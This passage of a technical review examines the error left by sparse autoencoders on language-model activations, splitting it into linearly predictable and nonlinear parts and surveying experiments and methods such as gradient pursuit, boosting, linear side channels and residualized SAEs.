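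The bigger weakness is that the experiment masked only latents the SAE had already learned, so all of them were common and distinct enough to be learned in training. The features an SAE actually lacks are presumably rarer and may be more crowded together.

### A test with random features

The method failed on activations that Engels and colleagues built from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time. These activations had no dense component and no introduced error, so under the three-term model, the reconstruction and the linear prediction should together have explained all the variance. Instead, the total explained variance followed a parabola as they deleted more features.

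The parabola follows from how evenly the many random directions cover the space. The full calculation also shows how predictable a single feature is. Suppose N independent features, each with variance v, cover d dimensions evenly.

1. The activation has a total variance of Nv, which is Nv/d in each direction.
2. Along the direction of any one feature, only v of that variance comes from the feature itself. A linear map can therefore predict the feature's strength with an R² of v/(Nv/d) = d/N.
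3. Now delete many features, which together hold a share f of the variance. If they also cover the space evenly, the error accounts for a share f of the variance in every direction and is independent of the rest.
4. The best linear prediction of the error is then fx, apart from a constant. Its variance is f² times that of the activation, and the variance of the error is f times that of the activation, so R² = f²/f = f.
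5. The nonlinear FVU is f × (1 − f).

In the experiment, d/N is 4,000/100,000, so the average feature is only 4% predictable. Shi and colleagues give d/N as the highest average R² that any linear readout can reach for features of equal variance. The feature frequencies followed a power law, which makes common features easier to predict and rare ones harder, but the average stays the same because the R² values of independent features that span the space always add up to the number of dimensions.

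Steps 2 and 4 give different answers because they describe opposite extremes, one missing feature and a great many. A single formula covers both when the missing features are a random selection:

R² = f + (1 − f) × d/N

| Share of variance missing (f) | R² of the error vector | Nonlinear FVU | Variance explained by reconstruction and linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
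| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The last column gives the parabola's values. When half of the variance is missing, the three-term model would attribute 24% of the activation's variance to introduced error, although the simulated SAE introduced none.

The contents of the two parts differ from the model's description just as much. If f = 0.3 and we ignore the small d/N term, the linear part is 0.3x. Since x contains all the features in their usual proportions, missing features supply 30% of the linear part's variance and learned features supply 70%. Subtracting 0.3x from the error leaves the nonlinear part, which is 0.7 times the missing features minus 0.3 times the learned ones. Missing features supply 70% of its variance, so when features are this crowded, the nonlinear part is the one made up mostly of missing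 features.

A sparse dictionary could still capture those features, because a decoder that knows their directions and searches for the few active ones can succeed where a linear map fails. Shi and colleagues cite a standard result that such a decoder needs on the order of k × log(N/k) dimensions when k out of N features are active. Here, that is 100 × ln(1,000), or about 690 before an unspecified constant, and the experiment has 4,000. If SAEs never learned what is in the nonlinear part, as Engels and colleagues worry may happen, the obstacle in this experiment would be finding the directions.

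Features can be very hard to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on activations made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance, close to the 69% explained by the layer-20 SAE with 16,000 latents, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much more frequent than others, the SAEs found 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. This supports the assumption that SAEs learn common features first. The experiment also shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance while learning few of the features.

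Real activations don't quite match the evenly crowded case. At layer 20, f falls from 0.31 to 0.22 between 16,000 and 1 million latents, so the nonlinear FVU in that case, f(1 − f), would fall from 0.21 to 0.17. The measured nonlinear FVU is lower, between 0.12 and 0.16 for the narrowest SAE, and stays roughly constant. The masked latents also didn't behave like random features. If 16,000 latents fired independently in 3,584 dimensions, the average latent would be at most 22% predictable, yet the regression made up for whatever was masked. This is probably because variance is unevenly distributed. A feature with variance v against a background of variance b along its direction has an R² of v/(v + b), so a few strong latents can have a high R² while thousands of weak ones have a low R².

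This suggests that the linear part will contain strong missing features and groups of missing features that occupy some directions with little overlap from other features, while rare features scattered among learned ones will mostly appear in the nonlinear part. Olah's "dark matter" consisted of features so rare that dictionary learning might never find them, so they seem more likely to belong there.

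### The sizes of the two parts

Engels and colleagues also tested each part by measuring how well a linear probe predicts its squared length. The prediction should be good for a sum of nearly perpendicular, non-negative features, for the same reason that missing features make the size of the total error predictable. They ran the test for all 329 SAEs on five vectors: the activation, the reconstruction, the whole error and its two parts. They left out one or two SAEs with an R² at or below zero and attributed those values to numerical instability.

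The probe predicted the squared length of the activation almost perfectly. It did notably worse on the nonlinear part of the error than on the linear part, and it also did worse on the whole error than on the linear part. Engels and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear part is probably not a sparse sum of the activation's features.

The activation's squared length is linearly predictable, which is evidence against extreme crowding. If there were 100,000 equally common features in random directions, the squared length would mostly reflect how many features were active, and a linear probe could explain only about 4% of the variation in that number. However, a large average activation would also make the squared length predictable. If a coordinate has a mean of 10 and varies normally with a standard deviation of 1, its square is almost a linear function of it, with an R² of 0.995, whatever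 causes the variation. Repeating the test after subtracting the mean would distinguish between the two explanations.

The linear part's high score is weak evidence that it consists of missing features, because that part is a linear function of x. If x is a sum of features, Bx is a sum of the same features with the same strengths, each in a new direction Byᵢ. Both learned and missing features can therefore contribute to it. In the random-feature example, the linear part is 0.3x, so it would get the same score as the activation itself, even though 70% of the linear part comes from learned features.

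A low score for the nonlinear part is consistent with introduced error, noise, or missing features in heavy superposition. In the random-feature case, the nonlinear part is mostly missing features, but the probe would explain only about 4% of the variation in its squared length. The test does show that the two parts differ, and that the nonlinear part is not a simple sum of well-separated features.

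### New SAEs trained on each part

If one part of the error contains more unlearned features, that part should be easier for a new SAE to learn. Engels and colleagues split the error of one layer-20 SAE with 16,000 latents into its linear and nonlinear parts, which are about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each part for about 100 million tokens. The SAE trained on the linear part ended with an FVU of about 0.54, and the one trained on the nonlinear part ended with about 0.59.

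They then compared how interpretable the new latents were. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read text on which the latent fired strongly and wrote an explanation. Using only that explanation, it predicted whether the latent fired on other text. The test set for each latent had 50 examples where it was silent and 70 where it fired, spread evenly from its weakest to its strongest activations. Latents from the linear part scored about 5 percentage points higher at every level of activation.

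Both differences are in the predicted direction, but they are small compared with the similarities between the two SAEs. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part explained 41% of that part's variance, and its latents were nearly as interpretable as the other SAE's. A sparse dictionary can therefore learn a good deal of the nonlinear part, whatever it consists of.

That doesn't settle whether the predictable part contains missing features, because introduced error could have the same property. On each token, introduced error is a sum of mistakes on the few active features. If the SAE always gets the direction of its "French" latent slightly wrong, the mistake is a fixed vector that appears whenever the text is in French. A new SAE could learn an easily explained latent for that vector.

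A new SAE trained on the linear part, Bx, could rediscover features that the original SAE already had. If the original reconstructs x as Dz + b, multiplying its directions by B gives a dictionary for Bx that uses the same strengths z. Comparing when the new and old latents fire would show how often this happens. A comparison with a wider SAE would also help, although earlier work that Engels and colleagues cite found that wider SAEs learn finer versions of existing features as well as new ones.

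The interpretability scores are also noisy. Shi and colleagues report an audit in which automated interpretability had a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.8, too low to choose reliably between dictionaries from one training checkpoint each. The 95% confidence intervals in the comparison of the two parts account for the choice of latents but not for chance differences between training runs. Training several SAEs on each part would show whether the 5-point gap is larger than those differences.

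### Which features a dictionary can leave out

The argument so far doesn't limit which features could be missing. Dorrell shows that training restricts what a dictionary can leave in its error. The result applies to a dictionary that minimizes squared error plus a penalty of 2λ times the total latent strength, and it assumes the best possible strengths rather than those an encoder computes.

The argument is about a missing feature with direction u and an existing latent with direction w. Suppose the latent's strength followed the missing feature slightly, rising when the feature is present and falling when it is absent. This would reduce the squared error if u and w overlap. But strengths can't go below zero, so the latent can't fall on tokens where it is off. The whole pattern must instead shift upwards, which increases the penalty. The dictionary is stable only if, for every latent, no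 such change reduces the squared error by more than it increases the penalty.

The cost depends on what the missing feature does while the latent is off. For a feature that is present with probability p, at strength s, and independent of the latent, the condition works out as

−λ/(ps) ≤ u·w ≤ λ/((1 − p)s)

With λ = 0.5, p = 0.01 and s = 10, the lower limit is −5, which no cosine can reach. The feature can therefore stay in the error as long as the cosine between its direction and the latent is below the upper limit of about 0.05.

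This partly supports the assumption that missing features are nearly perpendicular to learned ones, since an optimal dictionary wouldn't leave out a strong feature that pointed the same way as one of its latents. But being nearly perpendicular to each learned feature isn't enough to make a missing feature linearly predictable, because many small overlaps add up. Random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, well within the limit, yet a feature among 100,000 of them is only 4% predictable.

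A subtype of a learned category is different. Dorrell's example is a dictionary that has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador". When the dog latent is off, the labrador feature is absent, so it has only one value on those tokens. The permitted range therefore shrinks to a single point, the upper limit in the formula. Being perpendicular to the dog latent is no longer enough to keep the labrador direction out of it, and Dorrell concludes that the dictionary must absorb the direction into that latent.

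Absorbing it doesn't remove it from the error completely. Suppose that "dog" adds (1, 0) to the activation and "labrador" adds (0, 1), that half of the dogs are labradors, and that the penalty and the offset are negligible. The single latent that minimizes squared error points along (0.85, 0.53), between "dog" and "labrador":

| Token | Activation | Latent strength | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
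| no dog | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| other breed | (1, 0) | 0.85 | (0.72, 0.45) | (0.28, −0.45) |
| labrador | (1, 1) | 1.38 | (1.17, 0.72) | (−0.17, 0.28) |

The SAE reconstructs a labrador as a stronger version of an average dog. Its error is smaller on labradors than on other breeds, even though it lacks the labrador feature. The three-term model splits the labrador error into a missing feature, (0, 1), and an introduced error, (−0.17, −0.72), which mostly cancel. Their squared lengths are 1 and 0.55, but the squared length of their sum is 0.11. The variance of an error can therefore be split into separate amounts for missing features and introduced error, as in the table for layer 20, only if the two are uncorrelated.

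The regression can't separate them here either, because the latent's strength equals w·x on all three tokens. The SAE therefore behaves as a linear map, and its error is perfectly predictable, including the 72% of the squared error that falls on dogs of other breeds and any mistakes on "dog" itself.

Looser hierarchies fall in between. Dorrell considers a "yellow" feature that reaches full strength only in daytime and is weak otherwise. A dictionary with a latent for "daytime" can leave "yellow" in the error unless the two directions point away from each other. The missing features are therefore a biased sample. Training tends to blend narrow subtypes into the latents for their categories, but features that vary freely when every latent is off can stay in the error.

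These conditions are necessary for an optimal dictionary but don't guarantee one. They also assume no encoder and a penalty on strengths, and the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs have no such penalty. Dorrell checked the conditions on the error of SAEs trained on English web text by applying the SAEs to other datasets. The clearest violations came from latents that tracked formatting or byte-level details on web text but fired on white space in computer code. The code contained structure that a dictionary trained on it would have captured.

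### Dictionaries for medical text

Broad dictionaries are known to lack some features. O'Neill and colleagues cite Anthropic's SAE with 34 million latents, which had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs. Claude 3 Sonnet, the model it was trained on, can list them all. They intended their medical SAEs to fill such gaps in one subject.

They trained SAEs with between 16,000 and 1 million latents on Gemma 2 9B, using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens). Many of the latents were specifically clinical, such as ones for infectious mononucleosis and for the sense of taste. The Gemma Scope latents they list for the same kind of text include some for the word "often" and for forms of "get". These are selected examples and not a count, but they fit the idea that the medical SAEs learned features the Gemma Scope SAEs lack.

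The medical SAEs' errors are less linearly predictable, as the three-term model would predict if these SAEs missed fewer features. O'Neill and colleagues are also right that the total error is smaller. But they say the nonlinear remainder is smaller too, which contradicts their own finding of a higher nonlinear FVU, because on the same text a higher nonlinear FVU means a larger nonlinear remainder.

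Invented but realistic numbers show how their results can all be true at once:

| SAE | FVU | R² of the error | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.160 |
| Medical | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.175 |

The total error shrinks while the nonlinear part grows slightly, so the linear part must shrink by more than the total does. Under the three-term model, this means the medical SAEs miss fewer features but introduce more error on the ones they have learned. O'Neill and colleagues don't mention the increase in introduced error.

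The experiment provides some of the better evidence that the linear part contains missing features, because the error became less linearly predictable when the experiment changed what the dictionary had learned. The medical SAEs' lower floor for R² could account for some of that drop, so the evidence isn't decisive.

The two sets of dictionaries would allow a more direct test. O'Neill and colleagues already matched each Gemma Scope latent to its closest counterpart in a medical SAE. The medical latents without a close counterpart are the best available candidates for features that Gemma Scope lacks. Regressing each one's activation on the linear part of the Gemma Scope error, and then on the nonlinear part, would show which part contains the feature.

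## What each part costs the model and what reduces it

A large error would do little harm if it lay in directions that don't affect the model's output. To measure how much the model depends on each part of the error, Engels and colleagues replaced Gemma 2 9B's layer-20 activations with SAE reconstructions, then added back only the linear part or only the nonlinear part.

### Adding back one part at a time

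The test uses cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. For either part p, the share of the damage that it repairs is

recovered share = [loss(x̂) − loss(x̂ + p)] / [loss(x̂) − loss(x)]

Suppose the reconstruction raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.2, and adding back the linear part ℓ lowers it to 2.1. The recovered share is then 50%. The whole error is ℓ + n, so adding back ℓ leaves an error of exactly n. Each run therefore also measures how much the part that was not added back raises the loss on its own.

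Engels and colleagues compared each part's recovered share with its size, measured both as a share of the variance and as relative length. For most of the SAEs they tested, both measures predicted the recovered share reasonably well. The linear part may matter slightly more than expected from its size.

This can be interpreted in more than one way because variance and length measure the parts differently. If the linear and nonlinear parts are equal in size, each has 50% of the error's variance but about 71% of its length. A recovered share of 60% would be fairly close to both figures.

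For a small error e, the loss increases by roughly eᵀHe/2, where the matrix H describes how sensitive the model is to each direction. Substituting e = ℓ + n gives one term for each part and a cross term, ℓᵀHn. Every coordinate of n is uncorrelated with every coordinate of ℓ, so the cross term averages to zero if H is the same on every token. The two recovered shares should then add up to 100%, and each should equal that part's share of the variance if the model is, on average, equally sensitive to both parts.

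The nonlinear part therefore hurts the model's performance, so it can't lie only in directions that the model ignores. In the SAE with 16,000 latents, about half of the error is linear, so removing the linear part would leave roughly half of the damage. The remaining share would be larger for wider SAEs because more of their error is nonlinear.

### Comparison with random errors

Any change to an activation does some damage, so damage alone doesn't show that an error contains anything useful. A random error of the same length provides a baseline.

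In an early 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small, SAE errors looked much worse than this baseline. The experiment measured KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. SAE reconstructions of the residual stream produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much divergence as random changes of the same length as the SAE error. The gap was still more than twofold when only one token's activation changed, so errors accumulating over the text did not explain it. Shrinkage did not explain it either. The gap was smaller for SAEs on attention outputs, with ratios from 0.9 to 1.7.

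Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the gap but showed that it depended on an unsuitable baseline. A random direction weights all 768 dimensions equally, while real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If the model's output depends mainly on the directions in which its activations vary most, then most of a random change has little effect on the output.

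Their new baseline moves the activation along the difference between two other activations. They tried both real activations and random vectors with the same mean and covariance. Earlier researchers moved the activation towards another activation, which exaggerates the damage because it also subtracts part of the original.

With the new baseline, the divergence was generally much closer to that of the SAE errors. The two were nearly equal at layer 6, but the match varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappeared, which slightly overstates these results.

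The match makes sense given how predictable SAE errors are. The difference between two independent activations has twice the covariance of a single activation. An SAE that leaves the same fraction of variance unexplained in every direction also produces errors whose covariance is proportional to that of the activations, and its R² is the lowest that least squares allows. An error can therefore be as damaging as the better baseline without containing any particular missing feature.

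The model's response depends on more than covariance. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports plateaus around real activations, where GPT-2 barely responds to changes below a threshold size. Synthetic activations built from SAE latents lacked these plateaus, even when they matched some statistical and geometric properties of real latents.

Researchers could apply the better baseline here by generating random changes with the same lengths as ℓ and n and comparing the damage from each. This would show whether either part does more damage than a generic error of its size, which the proportional result does not establish.

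### Errors inside circuits

The error also creates a problem for researchers who trace circuits, which are diagrams of how latents in different layers produce a behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds the SAE's error back as a fixed term so that the model's outputs stay the same. The circuit then reproduces the model's behaviour but includes a component that nobody has interpreted.

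Researchers have tested how much that component matters for subject–verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B. In a sentence beginning "The girls that the assistants hate", the next verb has to agree with "girls". The researchers scored the model on a scale where 1 is its normal performance and 0 is its performance with every component fixed at its average value. Replacing the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages, in all but the last two layers, lowered the score to 0.13.

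Restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original strengths raised the score to between 0.75 and 0.85. This suggests that errors in earlier layers help the model compute features that the later SAEs capture. The researchers suspected that these errors contain intermediate steps of a computation spread over several layers, but ordinary missing features could also explain the result.

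A reader asked whether the linear or the nonlinear part of the error was responsible. If it was the nonlinear part, the error might only be keeping activations within the range later layers can handle. If it was the linear part, the error might contain features too weak to be worth a latent. One of the researchers replied that the error must contain information about the sentence, because swapping in the error from a sentence with a different subject made the other verb form more likely.

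This reply is a good argument against the first explanation, but it doesn't identify a missing feature. Suppose the SAE has a latent for plural subjects but always reconstructs that feature at half strength. The other half would be in the error, so swapping errors would still shift the verb. Swapping ℓ and n separately would answer the reader's question, and checking the result against the SAE's existing latents would help rule out this case.

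The same project trained linear probes to read facts from the error, such as whether a statement about a city was true. At first, these probes were more accurate than probes trained on the full activation. The advantage disappeared when the researchers switched to logistic regression, which produced better probes for both the error and the full activation.

The linear part, ℓ, couldn't have given the error an advantage, because a probe on it computes w·(Bx + c), which is also a linear function of x. A well-trained probe on x can therefore do anything that a probe on ℓ can. Only the nonlinear part could make something linearly readable that wasn't already linearly readable from x, and there was no sign of this in the corrected probe results.

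### A more careful encoder

If the nonlinear part consists of mistakes the SAE makes on features it has learned, choosing the active latents more carefully should reduce it. A standard encoder scores every latent separately in a single pass, so it can count the same part of an activation twice.

For example, suppose a dictionary has latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). An encoder that uses these directions gives scores of 3, 4 and 5. If TopK keeps two latents, the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 8), although the third latent alone would have reconstructed the activation exactly. A trained encoder can use different directions from the decoder to reduce this double counting, but each score is still a fixed weighted sum of the activation's coordinates.

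Gradient pursuit avoids the problem by choosing latents one at a time:

1. It starts with no active latents, so the whole activation (minus the offset) remains to be explained.
2. It adds the latent whose direction best matches what remains.
3. It adjusts the strengths of all the latents chosen so far to reduce the error.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it reaches the allowed number of latents.

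In the example, it picks the third latent first and has nothing left to explain.

Engels and colleagues ran gradient pursuit on the layer-20 dictionaries, allowing each token as many latents as the original SAE used. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, while nonlinear FVU stayed almost constant, so most of the improvement was in the linear part of the error.

This was the opposite of what one would expect if encoder mistakes made up most of the nonlinear part. Other research gives good reasons to expect those mistakes to be substantial. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that an SAE is faster but less precise than sparse coding, which solves a new optimization problem for every input. This loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only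 if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to find an optimal sparse code for every activation.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) suggests why closing this gap might achieve little. It compares SAEs with FISTA, an iterative method for finding sparse codes, on synthetic activations made from known features. With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly, even when there were 10,000 of them. With a dictionary learned by an SAE, it did not do meaningfully better than the SAE's own encoder. Many of the learned directions were wrong, so choosing better among them could not recover the true features.

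They also tested a method that uses FISTA while learning the dictionary. On eight text-classification datasets, classifiers that used its codes for Gemma 2 2B activations were 95.8% accurate on average, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. However, in the synthetic experiments, this method also learned large dictionaries poorly. With 5,000 features, the learned directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

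Another explanation, from Engels and colleagues, is that gradient pursuit mainly corrects easy linear errors such as shrinkage. A third possibility is that missing features overlap with learned ones. The nonlinear part can then be large even when the encoder makes no mistakes, as in the earlier example with random features. A nearly constant nonlinear FVU is therefore weak evidence that the original encoder was already good.

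### Predictions from earlier components

Earlier parts of the model, such as attention and MLP sublayers, may contain information about what a later SAE misses. Engels and colleagues took SAEs with 16,000 latents and an L0 near 60 on the components that feed into layer 20. They regressed the layer-20 SAE's error and its two parts on each component SAE's reconstruction.

The reconstructions from earlier components predicted 4% to 14% of the error's nonlinear part and 6% to 10% of the whole error. For this width, the first range equals 0.005 to 0.02 of the activation's variance. This improvement is modest, but possibly larger than the one from gradient pursuit.

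A linear function of another SAE's output can predict some of the nonlinear part, which no linear function of x can do, because that output is itself nonlinear. This doesn't necessarily mean that the earlier SAE found something the later one missed. Since n = L[x̂] − x̂, a regression on both x and x̂ would predict n perfectly by cancelling the SAE's contribution and returning x.

Part of this effect could carry over to earlier layers. If an SAE on the previous layer's residual stream has latents that fire on the same tokens, its output will resemble x̂ and therefore correlate with n. Engels and colleagues' caution about their 50% result for x̂ should probably extend to this SAE. SAEs on attention and MLP outputs seem less likely to have the problem because they reconstruct only what one sublayer adds.

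Predicting the whole error may be more useful for circuit analysis, because it replaces up to a tenth of an unexplained term with contributions from latents that researchers can inspect.

### A second dictionary for the error

An SAE that is missing features needs more latents, and the standard way to add them is to train a wider SAE. Researchers can also keep the existing SAE and train a second one on its error. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov et al., 2025) does this for specialized text. The second SAE takes the activation x as input and learns to output the error e. It has only 1,024 latents, about five of which are active on each token.

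They used layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and trained a separate second SAE for each type of text:

| Model and text | FVU before | FVU after | Cross-entropy before | Cross-entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, chemistry | 0.429 | 0.284 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Qwen, Russian | 0.545 | 0.275 | 4.716 | 2.060 |
| Qwen, UN debates | 0.307 | 0.226 | 2.464 | 2.279 |
| Llama, chemistry | 0.449 | 0.298 | 1.208 | 0.995 |
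| Llama, Russian | 0.343 | 0.287 | 2.538 | 2.411 |
| Llama, UN debates | 0.332 | 0.244 | 2.350 | 2.240 |

Performance on general text changed by less than 1%. Retraining the whole Qwen SAE on UN debates lowered FVU on those debates further, to 0.150, but raised it on general text from 0.281 to 0.485.

The improvement seems to come mainly from adding latents and training them on the right text. Koriagin and colleagues also added 1,024 latents directly to the Qwen SAE and trained only those, which gave the same FVU on UN debates with an L0 of 64 instead of 61. The similar result is unsurprising because, if the old latents stay fixed, reconstructing x with the new ones amounts to reconstructing e. The main difference is that the new latents must compete with the old ones to be active.

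Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the process to build a chain of eight SAEs, each trained on what the previous ones left unexplained. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the chain explained 99.5% of the variance, against 94.8% for a single SAE with the same total number of latents and comparable sparsity. Its latents also scored slightly higher on automated interpretability (0.814 against 0.805). Later SAEs in the chain tended to learn more specific features.

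Each SAE in this chain receives the remaining error as its input, whereas Koriagin's second SAE receives the original activation. Subtracting the part the dictionary has already reconstructed also removes that part's interference with the remaining features, much as gradient pursuit does. However, each SAE adds its own active latents, so the chain's description of each activation is longer than that of any single SAE in it.

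Neither of these papers splits the error into linear and nonlinear parts, so we can't tell which part boosting reduced. Boosting may be able to reduce both, since Engels and colleagues trained an SAE on each part and each explained more than 40% of its target. If the two SAEs' remaining errors are uncorrelated, adding both to the original SAE would lower its FVU from 0.31 to about 0.18. That is less than the 0.22 calculated for an SAE with a million latents, but the combined dictionary would need extra active latents on every token.

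### A linear side channel

The most direct way to remove the linear part of the error is to add the regression's prediction, Bx + c, to the SAE's output. For the SAE with 16,000 latents, this would lower FVU from 0.31 to its nonlinear FVU of 0.12 to 0.16. The cross-entropy test makes the same correction when it adds back the linear part, so this would also repair about half of the damage to the model.

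However, the channel doesn't show what the linear part contains. Suppose the dictionary lacks two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in some plane. The regression matrix copies everything in that plane. The matrix would be the same if the missing features pointed along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), so nobody could recover the features from it. The reconstruction improves, but the two features remain unexplained.

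A side channel also makes linear predictability useless as a test for missing features. If training finds the best possible channel, the remaining error is uncorrelated with every coordinate of x, so regressing that error on x gives an R² of 0 however many features the dictionary lacks.

Training an unrestricted channel together with an SAE would be worse still. The channel could copy x to the output, leaving no error and nothing for the latents to learn. Limiting the channel's rank (the number of directions it can pass on) prevents this. Engels and colleagues suggest low-rank dense side channels for subspaces that SAEs have trouble learning. A channel of rank 60 would pass on 60 numbers for every token, so an SAE with an L0 of 60 plus this channel should be compared with an SAE with an L0 of 120, not with the original SAE.

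Researchers have tested linear channels mainly in transcoders, which predict the output of an MLP from its input. Copying the input doesn't solve this task, so the channel can have full rank. The skip transcoder in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) computes

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

The W_skip term is the linear channel. In experiments on Pythia-160M, it improved the approximation of the MLP without lowering the latents' interpretability scores. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) adds that transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs and that the skip connection fixes this. However, the interpretability scores cover only the latents, not W_skip, and the paper that introduced the design left a deeper analysis of W_skip for later.

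Ordinary SAEs may already contain small linear channels. Delisle and Tan note that Sun and colleagues found pairs of dense latents in Gemma Scope with opposite directions, aligned with the direction of greatest variance. Since strengths can't be negative, an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If one has strength max(q, 0) along d and the other has strength max(−q, 0) along −d, their sum is always qd. When q is a linear function of x, the pair is a channel of rank one, apart from small values that a JumpReLU threshold removes. The pair uses about one active latent per token, but it gives researchers a single quantity to interpret, unlike a large matrix.

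### Removing predictable structure before training

A linear map can also remove part of the activation before the SAE encodes it. Delisle and Tan remove the component along the direction of greatest variance and add it back afterwards, which reduces the damage to the model by up to 44%. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) removes whatever a linear map can predict from an earlier layer.

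Their method starts with an ordinary SAE on the first of several chosen layers. For each later chosen layer, it fits a linear map plus a constant to predict that layer's activations from those of the previous chosen layer, then trains an SAE only on the prediction error. To reconstruct a later layer's activation, it applies the map to the previous chosen layer's reconstruction and adds the later layer's SAE output.

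This channel is easier to interpret than one that reads x directly, because its input is a sum of latent directions. A feature the model carries from layer 6 to layer 12 can keep its layer-6 latent instead of getting a new one. But the reconstruction at a later layer depends on the active latents of all the earlier chosen layers, so its effective L0 is higher than a single SAE's.

On Pythia-1.4B, these residualized SAEs explained 78.0–86.4% of the activation's variance, while ordinary SAEs explained 82.3–90.2%. But the residualized SAEs increased the model's loss less when each SAE received the original activations. In the best case, the loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model.

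When later SAEs received activations that earlier replacements had changed, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active latents, and residualized SAEs did better with 160 or 320. Poduval and colleagues used 160 on Gemma 2 9B, where replacing several layers in this way raised the loss by 0.74–1.09 with residualized SAEs and by 1.59–2.37 with ordinary ones.

At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, each part of a single SAE's error reduced the model's performance roughly in proportion to its size. These results show that this relationship does not always hold between different kinds of SAE. The SAE with the larger error can do less harm because the model is more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others.

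On Gemma, a classifier using five residualized latents was 90.1% accurate, against 86.5% with ordinary latents. But residualized latents usually did worse than ordinary ones in a test on Pythia that removes latents to stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. Poduval and colleagues suggest that removing residualized latents can also remove information the classifier needs.

Fine-tuning the language model can reduce the loss added by inserting an SAE, without changing the SAE itself. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) trained small low-rank changes to the model's weights. This closed 30% to 55% of the gap in cross-entropy loss across the Gemma Scope SAEs they tested. The adapted model works better with the SAE's output, but the SAE has learned no new features, and its latents now help explain a slightly different model.
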